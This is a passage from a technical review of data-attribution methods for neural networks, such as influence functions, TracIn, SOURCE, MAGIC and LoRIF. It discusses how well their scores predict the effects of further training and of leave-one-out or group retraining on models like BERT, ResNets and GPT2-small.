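Schioppa and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect such failures. They examined five assumptions behind influence functions and related scores, and argued that only the last one in the table sets a hard limit.

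| Assumption | Problem in neural networks | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity makes the final parameters a function of the example's weight | The loss isn't convex | A local argument needs only an invertible Hessian |
| Inverting the Hessian is numerically safe | Most eigenvalues are near zero and some are negative | Use only the directions with the largest curvature |
| The path of training doesn't matter | Training may never reach the point the formula describes | Follow the training steps |
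| The effects of separate steps simply add up | A change at one step alters the gradients at later steps | Include the missing curvature term |
| The parameters respond in proportion to a small change in weight | The runs with and without the change drift apart | Predict only a limited number of steps |

The local argument concerns parameters near $\theta^f$ at which the changed loss has the same gradient that the original loss had at $\theta^f$. If the Hessian is invertible, such a point exists for any small enough change, even when the model has not converged. In the model with 100 targets, stopped at 8, removing the target of 20 gives a point at 7.879, the same as the PBRF. Further training without that target instead moves the parameter towards the minimum at about 9.90.

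The additive assumption comes from TracIn, a method that adds up Grad-Dot scores from several checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate. With only the last checkpoint, it reduces to Grad-Dot. In the recursion from the section on non-convergence, the factor $I - \eta H_k$ multiplies the gap between two runs at each step. TracIn leaves out the $\eta H_k$ term, so it doesn't account for how the gap changes later gradients.

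Including this term improves the description of training but doesn't stop the runs from separating. Schioppa and colleagues continued training BERT and a ResNet from a checkpoint, with and without extra weight on a batch of 16 training examples. The distance between the two versions grew exponentially with training time, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the slower phase, the growth rate for BERT was between 30 and 130 per unit of training time. At the learning rate of 0.00001 used to train BERT, the distance would double every 500 to 2,300 steps.

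A first-order prediction can hold even when the distance grows exponentially. If doubling the extra weight always doubled the distance, the distance would grow at the same rate for every weight. But in the BERT experiment, the rate depended on the weight. This is more direct evidence than the exponential growth itself that the parameters had stopped responding in proportion to the extra weight.

### The test with 32 examples

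To see how this affects influence scores, Schioppa and colleagues fixed a checkpoint, selected 32 training examples and 16 test examples, and computed the scores once, at that checkpoint. For each training example $z_i$, they then continued training with $L(z_i;\theta)/100$ subtracted from the loss on every minibatch. They compared the test losses at each step with those from a run on the unchanged loss that used the same minibatches and random choices. At each step, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the resulting 512 loss differences and the scores. They repeated the experiment with new selections of examples, 25 times for BERT and 9 times for the ResNet.

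For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it peaked at only about 0.3 with the single-checkpoint version of TracIn and then declined more slowly. The scores also lost accuracy over time for the language model T5 and a vision transformer, though the vision transformer's peak was much higher than the ResNet's. Using three checkpoints instead of one didn't help for BERT, but training it with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam slowed the decline.

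The correlations also depended on the numerical method. When Schioppa and colleagues used conjugate gradient with the true Hessian, the correlations were always near zero, because the method assumes positive curvature. They switched to the conjugate residual method, which doesn't need that assumption. A researcher who tried only conjugate gradient might have concluded that influence functions had no predictive power.

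The experiment avoids two weaknesses of the earlier tests, because it subtracts a baseline run and keeps the training order fixed. But the change it makes is 500 times as large as a removal. Removing one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images means subtracting 1/50,000 of its loss, whereas the experiment subtracts 1/100. This gives the example a negative weight, which rewards the model for getting it wrong. Predictions of a true removal might stay accurate for longer.

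The decline may occur because the parameters stop responding in proportion to the change, or because the response stays proportional but shifts direction as the gradients and curvature change. Scores from the initial checkpoint can't account for either. A method that follows the training steps could in principle account for the shift in direction, so the experiment doesn't rule out all first-order predictions.

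Schioppa and colleagues conclude that researchers should test influence functions on limited further training rather than on retraining, and report the accuracy at each step.

### Correcting mistakes in a few steps

If the scores are accurate for only a few steps, one way to use them is to train for only that long. Schioppa and colleagues tried this on test examples that a model had misclassified. In one version, they found the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction, relabelled them with the test example's correct class, and trained on them for up to 50 steps. In another, they trained on the 50 examples that most opposed the prediction, without changing their labels. As a baseline, they relabelled random training examples from the class the model had wrongly predicted.

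Both versions did much better than the baseline for BERT on SST-2. On CIFAR-10, relabelling the supporting examples raised the average success rate by only 2% and reduced the number of steps by 6%. Training on the opposing examples didn't work there, because only 54% of them had the test image's correct label. With ten classes, an image that opposes "cat" may support "truck" when the right answer is "dog".

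In clean datasets like these, relabelling deliberately introduces errors. The method makes more sense when the influential examples were already mislabelled, so Schioppa and colleagues also collected 14 such cases from a dataset of toxic comments on Wikipedia. Correcting the matching training comment fixed the prediction in 3.0 steps on average, compared with 5.1 when they shuffled which training comment was paired with which test comment. It also left 98.1% of the model's other predictions unchanged, compared with 96.3% for the shuffled pairs.

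These results show that influential examples are more useful for correction than random ones. The experiments don't test whether a simpler way to find related examples, such as comparing the network's internal representations, would work just as well.

### A larger comparison

Wei and colleagues ran a broader test, with more methods and averaging over random seeds. They trained fully connected networks on four tabular datasets (Concrete, Energy, FICO and Folktables), a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and BERT on SST-2. They removed randomly chosen training examples one at a time, 100 from each tabular dataset and 50 each from CIFAR-10 and SST-2. Random selection doesn't favour examples that already have large scores, as the early tests did.

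Training continued with 100 seeds for each removal, making 10,000 runs for each tabular dataset. The learning rate was lower, in most cases a tenth of the original, because the model was already closer to convergence. The loss was measured on 100 test examples, or on the whole test set for Concrete and Energy. Within each seed, the average over all removals was subtracted, which removes the effect of extra training and any luck in the training order that affects every removal equally.

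They then tracked the cosine similarity between these measured effects and each method's scores as training continued. The whole project took around 3,000 GPU-hours. The table summarises the patterns.

| Method | Match with further training |
|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | Among the best at first, then declines |
| Grad-Cos | Usually below Grad-Dot, with a similar decline |
| DataInf | Very close to Grad-Dot and usually slightly better |
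| Conjugate gradient | Steady or rising, but below the first-order peak |
| LiSSA | Similar to conjugate gradient on the smaller table datasets, weaker on larger problems |
| LiSSA with the true Hessian | Consistently worse than ordinary LiSSA |
| EK-FAC | Worse than LiSSA on Concrete, Energy and FICO, and similar or better on the other three |
| TRAK with one model | Poor |

Conjugate gradient was too slow for CIFAR-10 and SST-2, and LiSSA with the true Hessian needed too much memory for SST-2. For the other methods, Spearman correlation gave similar results to cosine similarity.

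The early success of Grad-Dot fits the derivation in the previous section. Its success declined faster on some datasets than on others. Wei and colleagues suggest that models further from convergence move further in the same time, which makes the first-order approximation less accurate.

Influence functions kept more of their accuracy as training continued, and on Folktables conjugate gradient eventually overtook the first-order methods. But no influence function matched the first-order methods' highest similarity within the training lengths that Wei and colleagues tested. This surprised them, because influence functions usually do better than first-order methods in tests based on retraining.

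Part of the early gap may come from the damping of 0.01, which is much too weak to match the first epochs on Concrete. Wei and colleagues noticed that stronger damping improved the similarity, so choosing the damping separately for each training length might have given higher similarity.

The later scores still fell short of the first-order peak, and damping doesn't explain why. By then the gradients and curvature may have changed too much for any formula that uses only the starting point to be accurate. Wei and colleagues also point to Zhang and Zhang's finding that influence functions are inaccurate for weakly regularised networks.

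Differences between experiments may explain why the accuracy of influence functions was steady in some tests but declined rapidly in those that Schioppa and colleagues reported. The clearest evidence of steady accuracy comes from small networks trained on tabular data, whereas Schioppa and colleagues tested larger networks on images and text and changed the loss far more than a removal does. Wei and colleagues obtained much lower similarities to further training on CIFAR-10 and SST-2, the two datasets that both groups used, than on tabular data. They say one could argue that none of the methods is really similar to further training on those two datasets.

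### Why images and text were harder

Wei and colleagues looked for an explanation in the measured effects. On FICO and Folktables, removals helped and harmed the test predictions about equally, with a few large effects in each direction. On CIFAR-10, some removals had large harmful effects, but few had large helpful ones. This imbalance was greater after 11 steps than after one, and neither Grad-Dot nor Grad-Cos reproduced it well.

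On SST-2, only one or two of the 50 removals noticeably affected a typical test example. These were almost always removals of the same two phrases from film reviews, "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" and "a fresh infusion". Wei and colleagues infer that these phrases mattered for learning sentiment in general. The first is hard to classify because "hits" is usually a positive word.

When only two effects are large, small errors in the other scores can add up to a low cosine similarity. Suppose the true effects are 1, −1 and 48 zeros. A method that gets the two large effects exactly right but is off by 0.3 on each of the others has a cosine similarity of only 0.56, yet it would still identify the two influential phrases perfectly. The low similarity on SST-2 therefore doesn't mean the scores are useless for finding important examples.

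### Averaging over seeds

To see how much averaging helped, Wei and colleagues divided their 100 seeds into groups of different sizes and repeated the comparison for each size. The highest similarity along each curve rose with the number of seeds on every dataset, with most of the gain coming within the first 10 or 20 seeds. It rose most for the first-order methods and DataInf, and the improvement was especially clear on SST-2.

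The attenuation formula from the section on randomness gives a similar pattern if the noise variance in one run is about five times the variance of the true effects. One seed would then give 41% of the noise-free similarity, 10 seeds 82%, 20 seeds 89% and 100 seeds 98%. The ratio of five is only an illustration, but it is far smaller than the ratio of over 40,000 estimated earlier for retraining on CIFAR-10. Starting every run from the same model and using the same training order for different removals makes single effects measurable.

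This also limits how much noise can explain the poor agreement on CIFAR-10 and SST-2. If going from 20 to 100 seeds makes little difference, going from 100 to 1,000 should make even less, so the remaining disagreement must come mostly from the scores. For future tests, using 10 seeds would cut further training on SST-2 from roughly 1,000 GPU-hours to about 100, but the measurements would be somewhat noisier.

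### Further training and mislabelled examples

A gradient score can only be as useful as the measurement it approximates, so Wei and colleagues also tested whether further training can help find mislabeled examples. They flipped the labels of 20% of the examples they planned to remove, then used the measured effects to try to identify the flipped ones. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. After one epoch of further training, the AUC was 0.758 on FICO, 0.627 on Folktables and 0.995 on SST-2.

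The result on SST-2 is nearly perfect, although gradient scores approximated further training poorly on the same dataset. So the effects of further training can contain a clear signal even when existing scores don't match them well. But Wei and colleagues describe flipping the labels for further training and don't mention training the original model on the flipped labels. If the model had never seen them, their high loss would make them easier to find than errors the model had already learned.

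Comparing further training with the training loss would show how much further training adds. Koh and Liang made this comparison for influence functions, using logistic regression to detect spam in 4,147 emails with 10% of the labels flipped. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence found the flipped labels faster than checking those with the highest loss. But logistic regression has a convex loss and avoids most of the difficulties of neural networks.

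### Choosing the length and the optimiser

How well a score appears to work depends on when the experimenter stops training. Grad-Dot may look better after one epoch, and conjugate gradient after 20. Wei and colleagues suggest that the accuracy of the Taylor approximations might help in choosing how long to train. If the gradient scores no longer predict the effects of further training, the model may have moved too far for those effects to describe the original model.

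This criterion is circular when used to evaluate the scores, because stopping when Grad-Dot becomes inaccurate guarantees that Grad-Dot will look good. An experimenter could instead choose the run length without using the scores. They could limit how much the model's predictions may change on the full dataset, and check that the run is long enough by splitting the seeds in half and seeing whether both halves give similar effects.

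The number of steps is also a poor way to compare studies, because learning rates can differ. Wei and colleagues continued training BERT at a learning rate of 0.000001, a tenth of the rate Schioppa and colleagues used to train theirs. If Schioppa and colleagues kept their original rate when they continued training, ten steps in Wei's study would cover about as much training time as one step in Schioppa's.

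The choice of optimiser is harder to settle, because Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If Adam starts without a record of earlier gradients, its first step moves almost every parameter by the same distance, with the sign of its gradient determining the direction. Removing one example rarely changes a sign, so it has almost no effect on that step. Grad-Dot assumes that a parameter moves in proportion to its gradient, so it would predict the wrong effect.

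Wei and colleagues also tried Adam on the four tabular datasets, with lower learning rates than before. The overall pattern was similar, but on Folktables the first-order scores were most accurate after a few epochs instead of at the start. On Concrete and Energy, the accuracy of conjugate gradient and LiSSA peaked and then declined, so their steadiness depended partly on the optimiser.

The main experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent for the tables and AdamW, a version of Adam, for BERT, so the optimiser may account for some of the difference between the table and text results. Continuing the BERT run with plain gradient descent would help to show how much. It also wouldn't require Adam's record of past gradients, which people who download a model often don't have.

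## Predicting retraining itself by following the original run

Gradient scores from a finished model match the effects of further training to some extent, at least on tabular data, but they can look useless for predicting the effects of retraining. Wei and colleagues retrained their Concrete and Energy networks from scratch, leaving out one example at a time, and describe the results as "nearly uncorrelated" with the same gradient scores.

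Noise alone could produce that result. Wei and colleagues averaged further training over 100 seeds, but they don't give the number of seeds when describing the retraining comparison. At the noise level estimated earlier for Concrete, even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only 0.12 with one run per example, compared with 0.35 with ten and 0.77 with 100. A similarity near zero would therefore be strong evidence against the scores if each effect were averaged over 100 runs, but almost no evidence if it came from a single run.

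Mlodozeniec and colleagues did find a predictable signal on Concrete once they averaged over hundreds of seeds, but they used unrolled differentiation, whereas Wei and colleagues computed scores only at the end of training. The networks also trained for different lengths, one for 580 steps and the other for about 8,000. The two results are compatible, and we can't tell from either whether scores from the final model would do well on Concrete with enough seeds.

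### Carrying an example's effect through the run

Unrolling differentiates the final parameters with respect to an example's weight by following the calculation through every training step. The resulting derivative is a sum over those steps, as derived in the section on non-convergence, and it holds even if the run does not end at a minimum.

To get the effect on one output, it is easiest to work backwards. Let $K$ be the number of steps, and let $u_k$ describe how the final output would respond to a small change in the parameters at step $k$. At the end of training this is just the gradient of the output. Each earlier value follows from the next one:

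$$u_K = \nabla g(z,\theta_K), \qquad u_k = (I-\eta H_k)\,u_{k+1}.$$

The predicted effect of removing example $z_i$ is then

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} u_{k+1}^\top\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta_k).$$

The vectors $u_k$ don't depend on which example we remove, so one backward pass gives the predicted effects of all $n$ removals on that output. If we ignore the curvature, every $u_k$ equals the final gradient, and the formula becomes a sum of inner products much like TracIn's.

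In the model with 100 targets, unrolling comes very close to retraining for the original length. In all the columns below, a target is removed by subtracting its loss from the average.

| Removed target | Retraining, same length | Unrolling | Influence function at 8 | Adjusted further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.113 | −0.112 | −0.120 | −0.057 |
| 10 | −0.032 | −0.032 | −0.020 | −0.007 |
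| 0 | +0.048 | +0.048 | +0.080 | +0.043 |

The influence function uses each example's gradient at the end of training, when $\theta$ is 8, and assumes that the response has levelled off. Unrolling uses the gradients from the whole run, starting at $\theta = 0$, and includes only the response that develops during the run.

Unrolling still extrapolates from a small change in an example's weight to full removal, and that can fail badly. In the problem with two training points, unrolling a converged run predicts no effect, just as the influence function does, although retraining from $(0,0)$ changes the output by −2. Unrolling doesn't assume convergence, but it doesn't show what happens when the only example that determines a parameter is removed.

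The backward pass is difficult in practice because it needs the parameters from every step. GPT2-small has 124 million parameters, which take up about half a gigabyte in single precision. Saving them for 1,000 steps would take about 500 gigabytes, and saving the Adam optimiser's state as well would triple that.

### Dividing the run into segments

SOURCE, a method Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids most of this storage by approximating the run. It divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature and each example's average gradient as constant within each segment. It estimates both from checkpoints saved during the segment, using the EK-FAC approximation for the curvature.

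Within a segment, we can add up the steps exactly. Take one direction with curvature $c$, in which the example's gradient has a component $b$, and let the segment last for training time $t$. If the gap between the runs with and without the example is $d$ at the start of the segment, then at the end it is

$$e^{-ct}\,d + \frac{b}{n}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-ct}}{c}.$$

The first part is what remains of earlier effects, and the second is what the example adds during the segment. SOURCE applies this to each segment in turn. If there is a single, very long segment with positive curvature, nothing remains of the earlier gap, and the result is the influence function.

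Segments make a large difference when training has several stages with different data. Suppose a network trains for time 100 on one dataset and then for time 10 on another, and we remove an example that appears only in the first dataset. For simplicity, assume the curvature is the same in both stages.

| Curvature | Effect after stage one | Effect after stage two | Undamped influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
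| 1 | 1.0 | 0.00005 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 63.2 | 57.2 | 100 |

(The figures omit the common factor $b/n$.) The second stage erases the effect in the steep direction but leaves most of it in the flat one. An influence function computed at the final parameters counts the example's full effect in both directions, because it does not account for when the network was last trained on the example.

Bae, Lin and colleagues reported that SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods. The advantage was clearest in models that had not converged and models trained in several stages, where influence functions have the least justification. The tests removed groups of examples, so their results are weaker evidence about removing just one.

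SOURCE also inherits errors from its approximation of the curvature. The ASTRA algorithm reduces these errors by iteratively correcting the EK-FAC answer. In the ASTRA paper, using the more accurate products in SOURCE and in influence functions could considerably improve predictions of retraining. Some of the disagreement between gradient scores and retraining is therefore numerical error. But even an exact influence function at the final parameters would give the wrong answer in the two-stage example, because it doesn't account for the training history.

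### Exact derivatives for one run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, showed that the unrolled derivative can be computed exactly for networks of realistic size. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a small number of training states and recomputes the others when the backward pass needs them. For $T$ training steps, it takes $T + T\log T$ steps of computation and keeps about $\log T$ states in memory. In practice, they estimate that it takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once.

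Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice, and ask how this particular model would have turned out without the example. They call this single-model attribution. Most attribution methods instead aim to predict what would happen, on average over seeds, if someone trained a new model without the example. With the random choices fixed, the output depends only on the weights of the training examples, so in principle a method could predict it perfectly. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), a later paper that uses MAGIC, draws the same contrast with predictions about a freshly initialised model.

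A single-model prediction is closer than an average over seeds to what someone with one deployed model wants to know. But as the section on randomness explained, the answer can depend on whether the removed example's place in its minibatch stays empty. The average over seeds is less sensitive to such choices, and Ilyas and Engstrom point out that anyone who prefers it can get it by averaging single-model predictions over many seeds.

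To test their predictions, they retrained models without random groups of examples, keeping the randomness fixed, and calculated the LDS. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters that they fine-tuned to follow instructions. TRAK and EK-FAC scored at most about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. Part of that gap may arise because TRAK and EK-FAC were designed to predict averages over seeds, while this test fixed the randomness. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, while the other two methods' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude.

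Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) have since repeated the test with more seeds in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. They trained ResNet-9 ten times and fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter language model four times on 2,048 chunks of simple stories.

| Model | LDS, 1% removed | LDS, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 92M language model, TinyStories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

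The derivative is exact in all these cases, so any shortfall must come from extrapolating it to full removal. On CIFAR-10 the extrapolation gets noticeably worse as the groups grow, and Ilyas and Engstrom saw the same trend up to removals of 20%. Fine-tuning seems to be much easier to predict, possibly because the model starts from good parameters and doesn't move far.

All of this depends on smooth training, in which a small change in the weights of the examples changes the derivative only a little. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training procedures aren't smooth. This helps explain why they succeeded while the first-order predictions of Schioppa and colleagues soon failed as the runs drifted apart. An experimenter can often adjust the training procedure to make it smooth, but then the predictions are about a model trained with the adjusted procedure. Another workaround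 is to train for a few hundred steps and start the analysis from there. The analysis then can't measure the effects of the data used in those steps, which may include the early effects that a score computed from the final model is most likely to miss.

### Many outputs at once

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every output. For one CIFAR-10 test image, it takes about 15 minutes on an A100 graphics processor and predicts the effects of removing any of the 50,000 training images. For all 10,000 test images, it would take about 2,500 hours. TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for a single image, but their total running time barely increases with the number of test images.

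Chen and colleagues try to reduce the number of passes. A backward pass can start from any weighted sum of the test gradients, and it then returns the same weighted sum of the removal effects. With 50 well-chosen sums, one can try to reconstruct the effects on 500 images. Their best method for predicting retraining reached an LDS of 0.34 on CIFAR-10 with 50 passes and 0.45 with 100, compared with 0.91 for a separate pass per image. (Each of these passes also needs an additional forward pass through the training run.)

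Another of their methods came much closer to the exact table of effects, with a relative error of 0.16 after 100 passes, but its LDS was 0.34. The relative error gives most weight to test images on which the training examples have large effects, while the LDS counts every test image equally, so a method can reproduce most of the total influence and still predict the effects on a typical test image poorly.

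### Leave-one-out tests on language models

In an early study of language models, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, which included identifying harmful training data. They attributed this to uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, errors in the inverse-curvature products, and the loose connection between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour. But testing whether the scores identify harmful data doesn't measure how well they predict the effect of retraining without an example.

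*LoRIF* contains a more direct test, the 2,550 runs of GPT2-small mentioned in the section on cost. The training set had only 1,024 sequences from Wikipedia articles. The experimenters chose 50 of them at random, before calculating any scores, and retrained without each one in turn. They measured the change in loss on 487 other passages and averaged it over 50 seeds.

To keep the paired runs alike, the experimenters used the same initial parameters, data order and minibatches for the full-data run and the 50 others with each seed. They also switched off dropout and used only deterministic calculations. When they removed a sequence, its minibatch shrank from eight sequences to seven, and the later minibatches stayed the same.

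The experimenters compared the averaged effects with two influence scores. LoGRA compresses each example's gradient by random projection, and LoRIF compresses the stored gradients further to allow a larger projection. Both use only the finished model, but the experimenters calculated them for all 50 full-data models and averaged those scores too.

| Method | Mean Spearman correlation | 95% interval |
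|---|---|---|
| LoGRA | 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.377 |
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.408 |

So gradient scores from the end of training can predict leave-one-out retraining moderately well, at least in this setting. The noise that remains after averaging over 50 seeds lowers both correlations. If this noise accounted for half the variance in the averaged effects, for instance, LoRIF's correlation with the true expected effects would be about 0.56.

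The intervals are too narrow because they come from resampling the 487 passages, which all share the same 50 removals and trained models. Choosing a different 50 training sequences could shift both averages by more than the intervals suggest, though probably in the same direction.

The setting was also favourable. Each run had only 384 steps, which left little time for paired models to separate, and the low learning rate suggests that the runs started from pretrained weights. One sequence was about 0.1% of the data, far more than a document's share of a normal training set. The scores were averaged over 50 models, which someone with a single finished model could not do.

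The same paper tested groups of sequences from a much larger training set of 232,585. For each of ten passages, the experimenters removed the sequences with the highest or lowest LoRIF scores and retrained with three seeds. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is higher when the model predicts a passage less well.

| Sequences removed | Highest scores removed | Lowest scores removed |
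|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

Removing data also shortens training, because the number of epochs was fixed. This affects both columns equally, so the difference between them must come from which sequences were removed. The scores clearly separate helpful sequences from harmful ones. The table gives no information about the order within each group, or about whether any particular sequence in the top 128 mattered.

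### Why groups agree better than single examples

The main advantage of groups is a stronger signal, as the section on randomness showed. If effects add up and the noise stays the same, random groups of 500 CIFAR-10 images have a signal-to-noise ratio about 22 times that of single images.

It is tempting to think that errors in the scores also cancel out in a large group. They don't. Chen and colleagues show this with a short calculation. Let $a_i$ be the true effect of removing example $i$ and $b_i$ its score, with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$. If $S$ is a random group containing a fraction $p$ of the data, then

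$$\mathrm{Cov}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S} a_i,\ \sum_{i\in S} b_i\Big) = \frac{p(1-p)n}{n-1}\,\sum_{i=1}^n (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b).$$

The same factor multiplies the covariance and both variances, so it cancels in the Pearson correlation. If effects are additive and there is no noise, the correlation across groups equals the correlation across single examples. Errors in the scores accumulate in a group at the same rate as the true effects.

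Even so, a high LDS may not establish accurate single-example effects, because real effects include changes that a derivative can't predict. Even with all random choices fixed, removing any data can set off small divergences between the runs that have little to do with the content of the removed examples. These irregular changes may be as large for one example as for a group. If so, they would matter little in a test with groups but could overwhelm the effect of a single example.

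The last column of the next table gives an estimate of how much this matters for MAGIC's results. To calculate it, we treat the LDS as a Pearson correlation and assume that irregular changes of a fixed size account for its whole shortfall from 1.

| Experiment | Examples per group | LDS | Implied correlation for single examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, Ilyas and Engstrom | 500 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
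| ResNet-9, Chen and colleagues | 500 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 92M language model, Chen and colleagues | 20 | 0.995 | 0.91 |

The shortfall could also come from interactions within the groups, in which case the predictions for single examples would be better than the LDS suggests. Interactions must be part of the explanation on CIFAR-10, because the LDS fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when Chen and colleagues removed 5% instead of 1%. Irregular changes of a fixed size would not explain that fall, since they would matter less in larger groups. With an LDS of 0.91, the accuracy for single images could therefore be anywhere from very poor to nearly perfect. The possible range is much narrower for the fine-tuned language model, because the groups were small and the predictions were almost perfect.

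A few influential examples can also dominate the LDS. Suppose the effects of 1% of the examples have a standard deviation of 30, and the effects of the rest have a standard deviation of 1. A method that predicts the influential 1% exactly and gives every other example a score of zero has a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects, even though its scores are uninformative for 99% of the examples.

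A low LDS can be equally hard to interpret. In the LoRIF paper, the LDS was 0.34 on the large training set, and the leave-one-out correlation was 0.40 on the small one. The LDS experiment used over 200 times as many sequences and removed half of them at a time, though influence scores are meant for much smaller changes. With such different experiments, the lower LDS doesn't show that groups are harder to predict than single examples.

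### What each method requires

Every method in this section that follows the run needs information that a finished model doesn't contain.

| Method | Required besides the final model and data | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Nothing | Example gradients and approximate curvature |
| SOURCE | Checkpoints and learning rates | The same at several points in training |
| MAGIC | Everything needed to replay the run, and smooth training | Three to five training runs per output |
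| Leave-one-out retraining | The training algorithm | One training run per example and seed |

A developer who plans to use MAGIC should therefore record the seeds, data order and software settings before training begins. SOURCE needs only checkpoints saved at regular intervals, but it isn't exact. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model has full control of the fine-tuning and can follow it step by step. The language-model experiments with MAGIC used this approach, so their predictions cover the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data.

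Someone with only the final model and its training data could continue training and differentiate through the continuation. This would give exact derivatives and would probably predict further training better than any formula that uses only the starting point. But the result would still measure sensitivity, because the calculation doesn't include the original run.

A score calculated only from the final parameters and the data cannot always predict the effect of retraining. In the problem with two training points, runs from $(0,0)$ and $(0,5)$ end at the same parameters, yet the effects of retraining are −2 and +3. Any such score is the same for both runs, so it must be wrong for at least one.
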